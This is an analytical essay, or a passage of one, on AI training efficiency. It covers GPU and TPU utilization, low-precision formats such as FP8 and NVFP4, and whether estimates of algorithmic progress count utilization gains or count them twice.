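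Chips can also sit idle before a job starts. Wongpanich and colleagues found scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size in Google's fleet of TPUs, which left at most about 5% to gain from better scheduling. Goodput was highest for the largest and smallest jobs. Google avoids interrupting the largest because they are slow to restart, and the smallest finish quickly or are easy to place on other chips.

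Google withholds or rescales most of its other fleet figures, so they can't show how much average utilization has risen. It reports that overlapping communication with arithmetic raised throughput by up to 1.38x, and that a language model with 500 billion parameters reached 72% utilization on 1,024 TPUs. The study also describes how programs typically run inefficiently on a new chip and improve as engineers adapt the software to it. This fits Byrnes's argument that engineers keep repairing new losses in utilization. A company that replaces its chips often may therefore report flat average utilization even though its software for each chip keeps improving.

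### If utilization stays at 40%

Suppose a developer trains at 40% MFU on 12,288 GPUs and, a few years later, at 40% MFU on 122,880 GPUs of the same type. Arithmetic per second has grown tenfold. Measured against the earlier MFU, this growth comes entirely from the added chips, with no contribution from engineering.

Running the old software on the new cluster gives another answer. The constants for Megatron-LM put the starting point at 40%, and the same formula gives a rough prediction for the larger cluster:

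| Batch on the new cluster | Sequences per GPU | MFU with old software | Speedup from ten times the chips | Contribution of new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.05 | 11% | 2.8x | 3.6x |
| three times as large | 0.15 | 24% | 6.0x | 1.7x |
| ten times as large | 0.5 | 40% | 10x | 1.0x |

In each row, the last two columns multiply to ten. If the batch stayed the same size, the old software would waste most of the new chips, and better software would account for more of the gain than the chips. If the batch could grow with the cluster, the old software would have done just as well as the new software in a normal step. A larger dense model has a similar effect to a larger batch, because it gives each GPU more arithmetic.

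The first row extrapolates far beyond the measurements. In that row, each copy of the model would have about three micro-batches for eight pipeline stages, and the formula is probably too optimistic under those conditions, but engineers could choose a better layout without writing new software. The table also omits failures. If Meta's figures are right, better recovery from failures adds a factor of 1.8 at this scale, even in the last row, and MFU doesn't include that gain.

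Tests on a single cluster give smaller factors, such as MegaScale's 1.34x on 12,288 GPUs, part of which comes from changes to the model. These tests use a recent version of Megatron-LM as the baseline, so they compare two current systems. A comparison with software several years old would probably give a larger factor.

Last year's MFU is the right baseline for explaining or forecasting the growth of training compute. Ten times as many chips at the same MFU provide ten times the compute, and also multiplying by the 3.6x from the first row would be the double counting that Byrnes describes.

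The old software on the new cluster is the better comparison for estimating what would happen if systems engineering stopped while companies kept buying chips. Compute would still grow, but more slowly than the number of chips. However, 3.6x probably overstates what the engineering was worth, because a developer who expected only 2.8x the speed from ten times the chips would have bought fewer of them.

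A third comparison, for a developer who can't get more chips, is between old and new software on the same cluster. On 256 GPUs, MegaScale was 1.23x as fast as Megatron-LM. The gain was smaller than on 12,288 GPUs because a small cluster loses less time to communication.

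## How much of the gain comes from low-precision arithmetic

Engineers can also speed up training by storing numbers in fewer bits, because a chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers. In tests published in 2026, 4-bit formats made training 1.2x to 1.9x as fast as a 16-bit format, although chips that support them have a peak speed 4x to 8x as high in 4-bit as in 16-bit. Some of the speedup is needed to make up for a slightly worse model, and MFU can fall even though training gets faster.

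### What the formats store

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits that set its magnitude, and mantissa bits that set its precision. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently, so BF16 covers a much wider range with coarser steps. FP8 comes in two versions, named for their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 |
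|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.008 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 1.25 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 1.125 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Apart from the sign, FP4 has only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

The circuit that multiplies two mantissas grows roughly with the square of their length, so chip designers can fit more multipliers for short numbers into the same area. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the resulting peak speeds for the Blackwell generation. Compared with BF16, FP8 is 2x as fast on the GB200 and the GB300, while 4-bit formats are 4x as fast on the GB200 and 6x as fast on the GB300.

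Shorter numbers also take less time to fetch from memory, but this saving can be smaller than the gain in arithmetic speed. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. That cuts memory traffic by a factor of 3.6 compared with BF16, while arithmetic on a GB300 gets 6x faster. If memory was just fast enough to keep up with a multiplication in BF16, the same multiplication in NVFP4 would reach at most 59% of the 4-bit peak.

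### How training stays stable

An optimizer changes each weight by tiny amounts, which can be lost to rounding when the weight is stored in a short format. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, however many times the optimizer repeats the update. Mixed-precision training solves this by keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32. The optimizer updates the master copy, and the program converts it to the shorter format for the matrix multiplications.

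Micikevicius, Narang and colleagues established this method for FP16 in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017). FP16's range is so narrow that gradients below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ round to zero. The paper's solution, loss scaling, multiplies the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) by a constant before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by the same constant, which the program divides out in FP32 before updating the weights. With a constant of 1,024, a gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can store. One object detector in the paper failed to train without loss scaling but matched FP32 with a constant of only 8. On NVIDIA's V100, individual operations limited by memory or arithmetic speed ran 2x to 6x faster than in FP32. Developers rarely need loss scaling with BF16 because it has as many exponent bits as FP32.

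In 8-bit and 4-bit training, the program divides each group of numbers by a scaling factor so that the largest fits the format, and later multiplies by the same factor. Suppose the largest number in a group is 0.03. The 4-bit format FP4 goes up to 6, so the factor is 0.005. A value of 0.011 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and scales back to 0.010. If the group also contains an outlier of 3, the factor rises to 0.5 and the 0.011 rounds to zero.

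When a whole tensor (an array such as a weight matrix) shares one scaling factor, a single outlier can cause small values throughout the tensor to round to zero. Block-scaled formats such as MXFP8 give each small block its own factor, which NVIDIA describes as more accurate for tensors with a wide range of values. MXFP4, a 4-bit format, has one factor for every 32 numbers, and each factor must be a power of two. NVFP4, a newer 4-bit format, uses blocks of 16 numbers, stores their factors more precisely in FP8, and adds an FP32 factor for the whole tensor.

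NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for NVFP4 needs further safeguards:

- Stochastic rounding of gradients: 2.2 becomes 2 with a probability of 80% and 3 with a probability of 20%. The average is still 2.2, so errors don't build up in one direction.
- Random Hadamard transforms: the program mixes the numbers within a group, using random signs, which spreads an outlier across the group. It transforms both matrices in a multiplication, so the effects cancel in the product.
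- Higher precision where it matters most: about 15% of the network, mainly the last layers, stays in BF16. Master weights, accumulated gradients and the optimizer's data stay in FP32.

### The cost in model quality

DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in V3, with one scaling factor for each 128-by-128 block of weights and for each run of 128 activations. In theory, this doubles arithmetic speed compared with BF16, according to the company's technical report of December 2024. The report also describes trials on models with roughly 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, each trained on about a trillion tokens, in which FP8 kept the loss within 0.25% of BF16's.

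Four-bit training has reduced model quality more than 8-bit training. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format, and compared it with a version trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, averaging 56.7 compared with 59.5, though NVIDIA suspects that noise in the test explains the gap.

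Later experiments have narrowed the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined parts of several recipes and improved on NVIDIA's 2025 recipe by 0.24 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.36 points for a mixture-of-experts model. One of those parts, from *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026), rounds gradients without bias and with less than half the squared error of stochastic rounding. NVIDIA has also published results for larger models in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

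| Model trained in NVFP4 | Tokens | Compared with | Final loss gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9B | 38 billion | BF16 | 1.4% | Panferov and colleagues |
| 8B | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% | Agrusa and colleagues |
| 12B | 10 trillion | FP8 | just over 1.5% | *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* |
| 30B, of which 3B active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% | Agrusa and colleagues |
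| Mixture of experts, 8B active | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.6% | *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* |
| 550B, of which 55B active | 20 trillion | short BF16 continuations | under 0.4% on average | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others because NVIDIA did not train a full BF16 version of Ultra. Instead, it took copies of the model at three points in the 4-bit run, trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, and compared their losses with those of the 4-bit run. This shows how much BF16 lowers the loss within 74 billion tokens, which may be less than a full BF16 run would have lowered it.

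Closing even a 1% gap in loss can take many more training tokens. In another of NVIDIA's tests, on an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 ended with a loss about 2.5% above BF16's, and NVFP4 with one about 1.5% above. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If closing each percentage point takes 1.36x the tokens, closing a gap of 1.5% takes 1.36^1.5 ≈ 1.6x, and closing a gap of 0.4% takes 1.13x. These are rough estimates, because the rate comes from one model and one pair of formats. Developers can also close much of the gap by finishing the run in BF16.

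The safeguards are hard to drop. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, it diverged after 300 billion tokens (its loss rose and did not recover). They also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests can favour the wrong one. However, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dory1.0-4B*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without keeping the first or last layers in higher precision. Its architecture rescales intermediate results in every layer, which may explain why it remained stable.

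Ultra's training diverged twice, first after about 8 trillion tokens. Engineers had reduced the precision of the output layer's accumulated gradients from FP32 to BF16 to speed up communication, and NVIDIA traced the divergence to that change. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and restored FP32. NVIDIA never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 did not prevent it, so 4-bit arithmetic was probably not the immediate cause. NVIDIA returned to the checkpoint at 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate early, and shortened the run.

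### Theoretical and measured speed

Panferov and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU whose NVFP4 peak is 8x its BF16 peak. Switching from BF16 to NVFP4 raised training speed from 28,000 tokens a second to 52,000, or 1.85x. The 4-bit multiplications took 22% of the training time, and converting numbers to 4 bits took another 13%. The remaining 65% was spent on attention, normalization, the output layer and other operations that the format does not speed up. Even if the 4-bit multiplications and conversions took no time, training would be only 2.9x as fast as in BF16.

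On a server with eight B200s, whose NVFP4 peak is 4x the BF16 peak, the speedup rose from 1.48x for a 3.3-billion-parameter model to 1.68x for an 11-billion-parameter model. Larger models gain more because the arithmetic in a matrix multiplication grows faster than the number of values the chip has to convert. In separate tests of the layers that use 4-bit arithmetic, conversion cancelled the gain on B200s for models smaller than about 3 billion parameters. These layers ran up to 2.5x faster in a 22-billion-parameter model.

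Fishman and colleagues report a smaller gain of about 1.2x for the NVFP4 part of their run. They used BF16 for the last 1.5 trillion of 6 trillion tokens. If every token had taken equally long in BF16, the speedup over the whole run would be 1.14x. The true figure is lower, because the BF16 phase passed each token through some layers several times.

The safeguards account for some of the missing speed. In *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model ran 21% faster on a GB200 when Hadamard transforms were removed and the last 16 of its 112 eligible layers ran in 4 bits instead of BF16. The timing covers only the forward and backward passes, so the effect on a whole training run would be smaller.

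The extra tokens also reduce the gain. Panferov and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.6x for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. By the estimate above, closing the 1.2% loss gap of Agrusa and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.45x the tokens, leaving a net gain of only 1.1x. This figure combines results from different models. It also assumes that the developer closes the gap entirely with extra 4-bit training, and finishing in BF16 would probably give a larger gain.

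### When the denominator changes

Suppose a developer trains at 50% of a chip's BF16 peak, P, then switches to FP8, whose peak is twice as high, and reaches 35% of that:

BF16 speed = 0.50 × P = 0.50P

FP8 speed = 0.35 × 2P = 0.70P

Switching to lower precision doubles peak throughput but lowers MFU by 30%, from 50% to 35%, so training is 1.4x as fast. MFU would have to fall below 25% before the switch slowed training down. In the sum of logarithms for effective compute, peak throughput adds 0.693 and utilization subtracts 0.357, for a net gain of 0.336.

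BF16-equivalent utilization avoids the apparent loss by dividing the observed speed by the BF16 peak, whatever format the run uses. In the example, this measure rises from 50% to 70%. Llama 4 Behemoth's 39% is also BF16-equivalent.

DeepSeek reports that it trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million GPU-hours. The same calculation, six times parameters times tokens, gives a total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or an average of about 343 TFLOP/s per GPU. The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak arithmetic speed but slower links between chips.

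| Run | Share of the peak in the format used | BF16-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Example in BF16 | 50% | 50% |
| Example in FP8 | 35% | 70% |
| RTX 5090 in BF16 | 92% | 92% |
| RTX 5090 in NVFP4 | 21% | 170% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 | 17% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8 | 20%, if H100s | 39%, if H100s |

Either measure gives the right training compute if the analyst multiplies it by the matching peak. Multiplying the example's 35% by the BF16 peak would halve the estimate, and multiplying its 70% by the FP8 peak would double it. Assuming a typical utilization such as 30% carries a similar risk, because typical values come mostly from 16-bit runs. For DeepSeek-V3, 30% of the BF16 peak is close to the actual speed, but 30% of the FP8 peak is 1.7 times the actual speed.

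Utilization measured against a chip's 4-bit peak also has a ceiling well below 100%, because some of the arithmetic stays in BF16. If 85% of the operations run 4x as fast as in BF16 and the rest run at BF16 speed, a chip that is never idle is 1 / (0.85/4 + 0.15) = 2.76x as fast as it would be entirely in BF16, or 69% of its 4-bit peak. On a GB300, where 4-bit arithmetic is 6x as fast as BF16, the ceiling with the same split is 57%.

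### Whether the credit belongs to hardware or software

A new number format speeds up training only if the chip supports it and engineers can get a model to learn with it. NVIDIA's earlier NVFP4 experiments, apparently including the 12-billion-parameter run, simulated the format by rounding numbers to 4 bits and then multiplying them in BF16. Simulation shows how the format affects the loss but cannot save time, because the chip still does the BF16 multiplications and also has to convert the numbers. A chip with 4-bit units doesn't help either if the training recipe makes the model diverge.

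The gain clearly belongs to software when the hardware stays the same. A developer who already owns B200s and switches from BF16 to NVFP4 gets the 1.5x to 1.7x speedup without buying anything. But a developer who replaces H100s, which have no 4-bit units, gets the same speedup together with a new chip, as in Byrnes's example of double counting. How to divide the credit is then a matter of convention. Splitting a 1.4x gain equally on a logarithmic scale would give hardware and software 1.18x each.

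New numeric formats seem to come into general use slowly after chips support them. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 each reached half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. If FP8 follows this pattern, it would become standard around 2028. The delay includes the time developers took to buy the new chips as well as the software work. Epoch could identify the format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many leading developers no longer disclose it.

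Epoch AI has also estimated the total gain from lower precision. Its *Data on AI Models*, a database with summaries of the main trends, puts the gain at 8x over ten years, or 1.23x a year. This helps explain why the power needed to train frontier models has only doubled each year while training compute has grown about fourfold. Epoch lists lower-precision formats separately from a 12x gain in hardware efficiency and a 4x increase in the length of training runs. The three factors multiply to 384x, and lower-precision formats account for 35% of that on a logarithmic scale.

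Going from 32 bits to 8 would make arithmetic only 4x faster if speed doubled each time the number of bits halved. The 8x figure therefore probably includes some of the benefit of tensor cores, which NVIDIA introduced for 16-bit arithmetic. If the figure describes peak speeds, it also overstates the gain in training speed wherever utilization fell after a change of number format.

Epoch classifies the gain from lower precision differently in other work. Its forecast of power demand to 2030 counts the move to lower precision as a gain in hardware energy efficiency. Its breakdown of training compute growth has no separate entry for number formats, so any gain from them can appear only in chip speed. Chip speed grew 1.41x a year in data starting in 2018 but 1.6x a year in data starting in 2017, perhaps because the earlier start captures more of the move to tensor cores.

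How to combine these figures depends on whether the hardware trend holds precision fixed. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, holds it at 16 bits, finds that performance grows 36% a year, and treats the gains from better formats and tensor cores as additional. An analyst can multiply that trend by a separate gain from FP8 or FP4, but a trend based on each chip's fastest format already includes that gain, so multiplying would count it twice.

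## Whether estimates of algorithmic progress count these gains

Most estimates of algorithmic progress leave out utilization gains, because they measure how many operations a model needs to reach a given performance. Faster kernels, better parallelism and lower-precision number formats make those operations faster or cheaper but don't reduce their number. Estimates in dollars include these gains but don't separate them from the effects of cheaper chips and better training data. Some studies calculate the number of operations from chip time and an assumed utilization, so a rise in utilization can look like a better algorithm.

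### Estimates that count operations

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, got their 44-fold gain for image classifiers from a product of three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs

EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient network in Hernandez and Brown's study, needed 22 times fewer epochs (passes through all the training images) than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per epoch, so it used 44 times less compute in total. A software tool calculated the FLOP per image from each network's structure, so GPU speed did not affect the result. Hernandez and Brown state that they do not count gains from lower precision, higher GPU utilization or better kernels, and they list these omissions among the reasons why 44x may be too low.

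Counting operations can also overstate how much time a new design saves. ShuffleNet, another network in the study, needed 5.5 times fewer FLOP per epoch than AlexNet, which its designers attributed largely to its sparser structure. But GPUs handle sparse matrices less efficiently than dense ones. If ShuffleNet ran at half of AlexNet's utilization, it would finish each epoch only 2.75 times as fast as AlexNet.

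For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In outline, it reads:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N · e^(g_N · t)

D_eff = D · e^(g_D · t)

L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years since a reference date. A, B, α and β are constants. The growth rates g_N and g_D describe how quickly each parameter and each token becomes more effective. Since training compute is about 6·N·D, the two rates add up to the growth rate of algorithmic progress. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8x efficiency gain per year that is usually reported as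 "3x".

The halving time is very uncertain. An earlier version of the paper gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 64x to 1.5x a year. Epoch AI explains that the interval widened when they updated the data.

Ho and colleagues name FlashAttention among the innovations behind progress in language models, but it doesn't change any term in their formula. By their count, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, whether attention runs as one fused kernel or three separate kernels. The fused kernel computes exactly the same attention, so the model's error doesn't change either.

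FlashAttention could still affect the estimate indirectly by allowing longer training sequences. Dao and colleagues found that these made GPT-2 small better at predicting text. Longer sequences require more compute for attention, which 6·N·D leaves out, so the whole improvement would count as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues report that their main results hold when they vary context length, which suggests the effect is small.

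The Transformer probably brought a larger gain in utilization, which doesn't show up in operation counts. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, processes a text one token at a time because each step depends on the one before. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a training sequence together, in large matrix multiplications that suit a GPU. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer cut the FLOP needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. They note that this may understate its value if the architecture also made it easier to use more compute. Any gain in utilization is in addition to the factor of 7.2.

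A statistical fit to published models reveals little about single innovations. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models with and without particular innovations and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Multiplying the gains from separate tests predicted a total of 21.7x over an LSTM, but the innovations together gave only 7.9x, or two-thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale. As Byrnes points out, the parts of a modern Transformer work well as a package, so removing any one of them loses more than its share of the total gain. Multiplying published kernel speedups also overstates their total, though for a different reason.

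Gundlach and colleagues say that their measure omits FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, and parallelism, which makes large runs feasible. Extrapolated to 2023, their experiments and some estimates from other papers give a gain of 3,360x since the LSTM, compared with 22,000x in the earlier study by Ho and colleagues. The omissions can't explain this 6.5-fold gap, because both studies count operations and leave out utilization. Gundlach and colleagues suggest better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in their extrapolation as possible explanations.

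However, better systems software can raise this kind of estimate by making larger runs possible. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM in these experiments grew from 6.3x at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶, or by a factor of about 1.3 for each doubling of compute. If new kernels let a developer double a training run on the same chips, the measured gain over the LSTM rises by that factor, although nobody has improved the algorithm. If the baseline were an earlier Transformer, the increase would be close to zero. The 1.3x figure comes from very small models and may not hold for large ones.

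### Estimates that assume a utilization rate

When a developer doesn't publish enough for outsiders to count operations, analysts work from chip time, peak throughput and a utilization rate. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed a rate of 30% when they could not derive one, as Epoch AI's guide recommends. The size of the resulting error depends only on the true rate:

estimated compute / true compute = 0.30 / true utilization

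Suppose two models, published four years apart, reach the same accuracy, and each took 10²³ FLOP to train. There has been no algorithmic progress between them. The first ran at 20% utilization and the second at 40%:

first model: 10²³ × 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

second model: 10²³ × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 × 10²³ FLOP

The second model appears to need half as much compute. Over four years, this spurious gain of 2x comes to 1.19x a year. If a study of such models found algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the true rate would be 3 / 1.19, or about 2.5x. On a logarithmic scale, the error makes up 16% of the measured trend:

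ln 1.19 / ln 3 = 0.17 / 1.10 ≈ 16%

Published utilization roughly doubled in the two years from GPT-3 to PaLM and has stayed about level since. The doubling would inflate a study's estimate of algorithmic progress over those two years by 1.5x a year. Epoch AI's average trend in utilization, 1.1x a year, would account for 9% of measured algorithmic progress of 3x a year, on a log scale.

The error can reverse with newer number formats. An analyst who assumed that DeepSeek-V3 trained at 30% of the FP8 peak would overestimate its compute, making its algorithms look 1.7 times less efficient than they were.

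The error doesn't necessarily distort effective compute. In the example with the two models, the analyst overstates algorithmic progress by 2x and understates the growth of training compute by 2x. These errors cancel when the two estimates are multiplied, as long as both come from the same data.

Many calculations of effective compute combine estimates of algorithmic progress and training compute growth that come from different data, so they can count a utilization gain twice or leave it out. For example, Ho and colleagues multiply their own estimate of a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain, based on parameters and tokens, by other researchers' estimate of roughly million-fold growth in training compute, to get an increase in effective compute of about 22-billion-fold since 2014. To the extent that the compute estimate assumed a constant utilization rate, that total leaves out any rise in utilization.

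Hernandez and Brown made a similar calculation for 2012 to 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in compute by a 25-fold algorithmic gain, for a combined gain of 7.5 million times. They split the increase in compute between Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips) and a remainder they call money and parallelization. If training runs used chips more efficiently in 2018 than in 2012, that gain is included in the remainder and looks like higher spending.

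Other breakdowns have no category for utilization gains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) divides the fall in training costs into improvements in FLOP per dollar, at about 1.3x a year, and in performance per FLOP, at about 3x a year. If FLOP per dollar refers to peak speed, neither includes better use of the chips. The paper calculates that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. Algorithmic progress alone accounts for that drop if utilization stays constant. If utilization rises, the model would need slightly fewer chips than the paper calculates.

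### Whether one study captures faster libraries

Erdil and Besiroglu say their method captures gains from "software-for-hardware" that Hernandez and Brown may have missed. One test of this claim is the earlier example of a network whose training time fell from 100 GPU-hours to 40 with newer libraries.

If a faster library raises utilization by a factor of 2.5, a training run still takes the same number of operations, so estimates that count operations don't include the gain. Estimates based on GPU-hours and true utilization don't include it either, because the hours fall by the same factor. The gain is counted as algorithmic progress only if the analyst works from GPU-hours and assumes 30% utilization both times, which makes estimated compute fall to 40% of its former level.

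Erdil and Besiroglu's method therefore picks up gains from faster libraries only where its compute estimates are wrong. They describe these estimates as counts of operations, with the chip-time method as a second option, but don't say how many models needed the second option. If a quarter of the models did, evenly spread over the years, the spurious 1.19x a year in the example would shrink to about 1.04x, compared with their measured rate of about 2.5x a year.

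Faster libraries also could not explain why they found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. They found 2.5x a year, compared with 1.68x, a difference of a factor of 1.5. Even if every compute estimate had come from chip time and an assumed utilization of 30%, actual utilization would have had to rise 1.5x a year to produce this gap. Over seven years, that is an 18-fold increase, for example from 5% to 90%.

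The accuracy level makes a much larger difference. In their data, the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 0.67 months for 88% accuracy.

Retraining an old network can hide progress. Hernandez and Brown believe that their copy of AlexNet started from better initial parameter values than the original, which can help a network learn in fewer epochs and so reduce the FLOP count. Newer kernels also made their copy faster, but this had no effect on the 44x estimate because it measures FLOPs.

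### Estimates in dollars

A comparison of training costs includes gains in utilization along with everything else that makes training cheaper. Hernandez and Brown discuss DawnBench, a contest to train an image classifier to put the right label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of images. The cost fell by a factor of 184 in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60. They calculate that the FLOP needed for this accuracy had fallen by 10x in four years. Even if the contestants had used all of those improvements, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and higher utilization would have to account for the remaining factor of 18.

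Chips don't improve that much in a year, so prices and utilization probably account for most of the 18x. Hernandez and Brown conclude that both can contribute noticeably to training efficiency. The gain is also close to Byrnes's guess of 20x for optimizing a careless first implementation. Like his figure, it depends on a poor starting point and is weak evidence about long-run growth.

Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the cost of training a model to GPT-2's level over a longer period. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for 168 hours, at $8 per unit per hour, or about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later wrote nanochat, a program that takes three hours on eight H100s, at a cost of $73, to train a small language model that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years,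 halving every nine months.

Byrnes suggests how the factor of 600 might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 1.29x | 28% |
| Better data | 8x | 1.35x | 33% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 1.26x | 25% |
| Optimizations | 2.5x | 1.14x | 14% |

Only the hardware figure, a 30% annual improvement in FLOP per dollar, comes from data. Byrnes offers the other figures as an example of how the numbers could add up, and says he did not check them in detail.

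Different estimates of the other factors can shrink the 2.5x or eliminate it. Rahman's figure for growth in 16-bit performance, 36% a year, would give 8.6x over seven years if chip prices had stayed the same. Optimizations would then account for only 600 / (8.6 × 8 × 5), or 1.7x. If better data was worth 20x instead of 8x, nothing would remain for optimizations. Byrnes also notes that newer GPUs may suit Transformers better in ways not reflected in their peak speeds, in which case some of the gain attributed to optimizations came from hardware.

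His factors for data and learning algorithms come to 40x, or 1.7x a year. Only these gains could show up in a count of operations, and they are slower than the 2.8x a year that Ho and colleagues found, probably because nanochat reproduces a small model from 2019. Gundlach and colleagues found much less progress at small scales, where newer methods have a smaller advantage.

*The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and co-authors, studies the price of running models rather than training them. It finds that, for frontier models, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 5x to 10x a year. The researchers then considered only open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining fall of about 3x a year to more efficient algorithms.

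Utilization gains are part of that 3x, since dividing by hardware prices doesn't remove them. If providers doubled their utilization over two years, that would contribute 1.4x a year, or about a third of the 3x on a logarithmic scale. Prices alone can't distinguish this gain from the gain due to smaller models that perform equally well. Byrnes thinks the main cause is distillation, in which developers use a large model's output to train a small one. The 3x describes the cost of using models, so it doesn't belong in a calculation of training compute.

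### The faster recent estimates

Estimates since 2025 are often much higher than 3x a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Their main method gives 6x a year, according to Epoch AI. They also looked for newer models that match an older one's capability with less compute. This second method gives a median of about 10x, with results from 2x to 400x, and they call it quite unreliable. Epoch AI also lists an estimate of 3x a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025).

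Aaron Scher used a similar direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate is 16x a year and his weighted average is 57x. His overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

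| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7x | — | image classifiers, 2012–2019 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5x | 1.4x–10x (95% interval) | image classifiers since 2012 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | — | language models, 2012–2023, extrapolated from small experiments |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8x | 1.5x–64x (90% interval) | pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 |
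| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2x–40x (95% interval) | mostly pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6x | 2x–50x (across model families) | mostly pretraining |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison | 10x | 2x–400x (all results) | mostly pretraining |
| Scher, median | 16x | 2x–30,000x (all levels) | language models, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | 2x–50x (80% interval) | all training of language models |

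Utilization gains cannot explain the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. All these estimates measure savings in the FLOP needed for training, which utilization does not change. Even if they measured savings in dollars, utilization gains could not raise 3x a year to 10x. Utilization would have to improve 3.3x every year, but a developer at 30% of peak could gain at most 3.3x in total.

Anson Ho, who made Epoch AI's guess in early 2026, offers other explanations. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a rate of 10x a year implies a million-fold gain between them, though their designs are fairly similar. Ho credits much of it to better data and to innovations that work better at larger scales. Distillation can also produce large apparent gains, because analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of BERT's performance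 with 3% of the compute. Ho's guess also includes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions. If utilization had doubled between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 and the estimate had included that doubling, it would explain only 5% of the million-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

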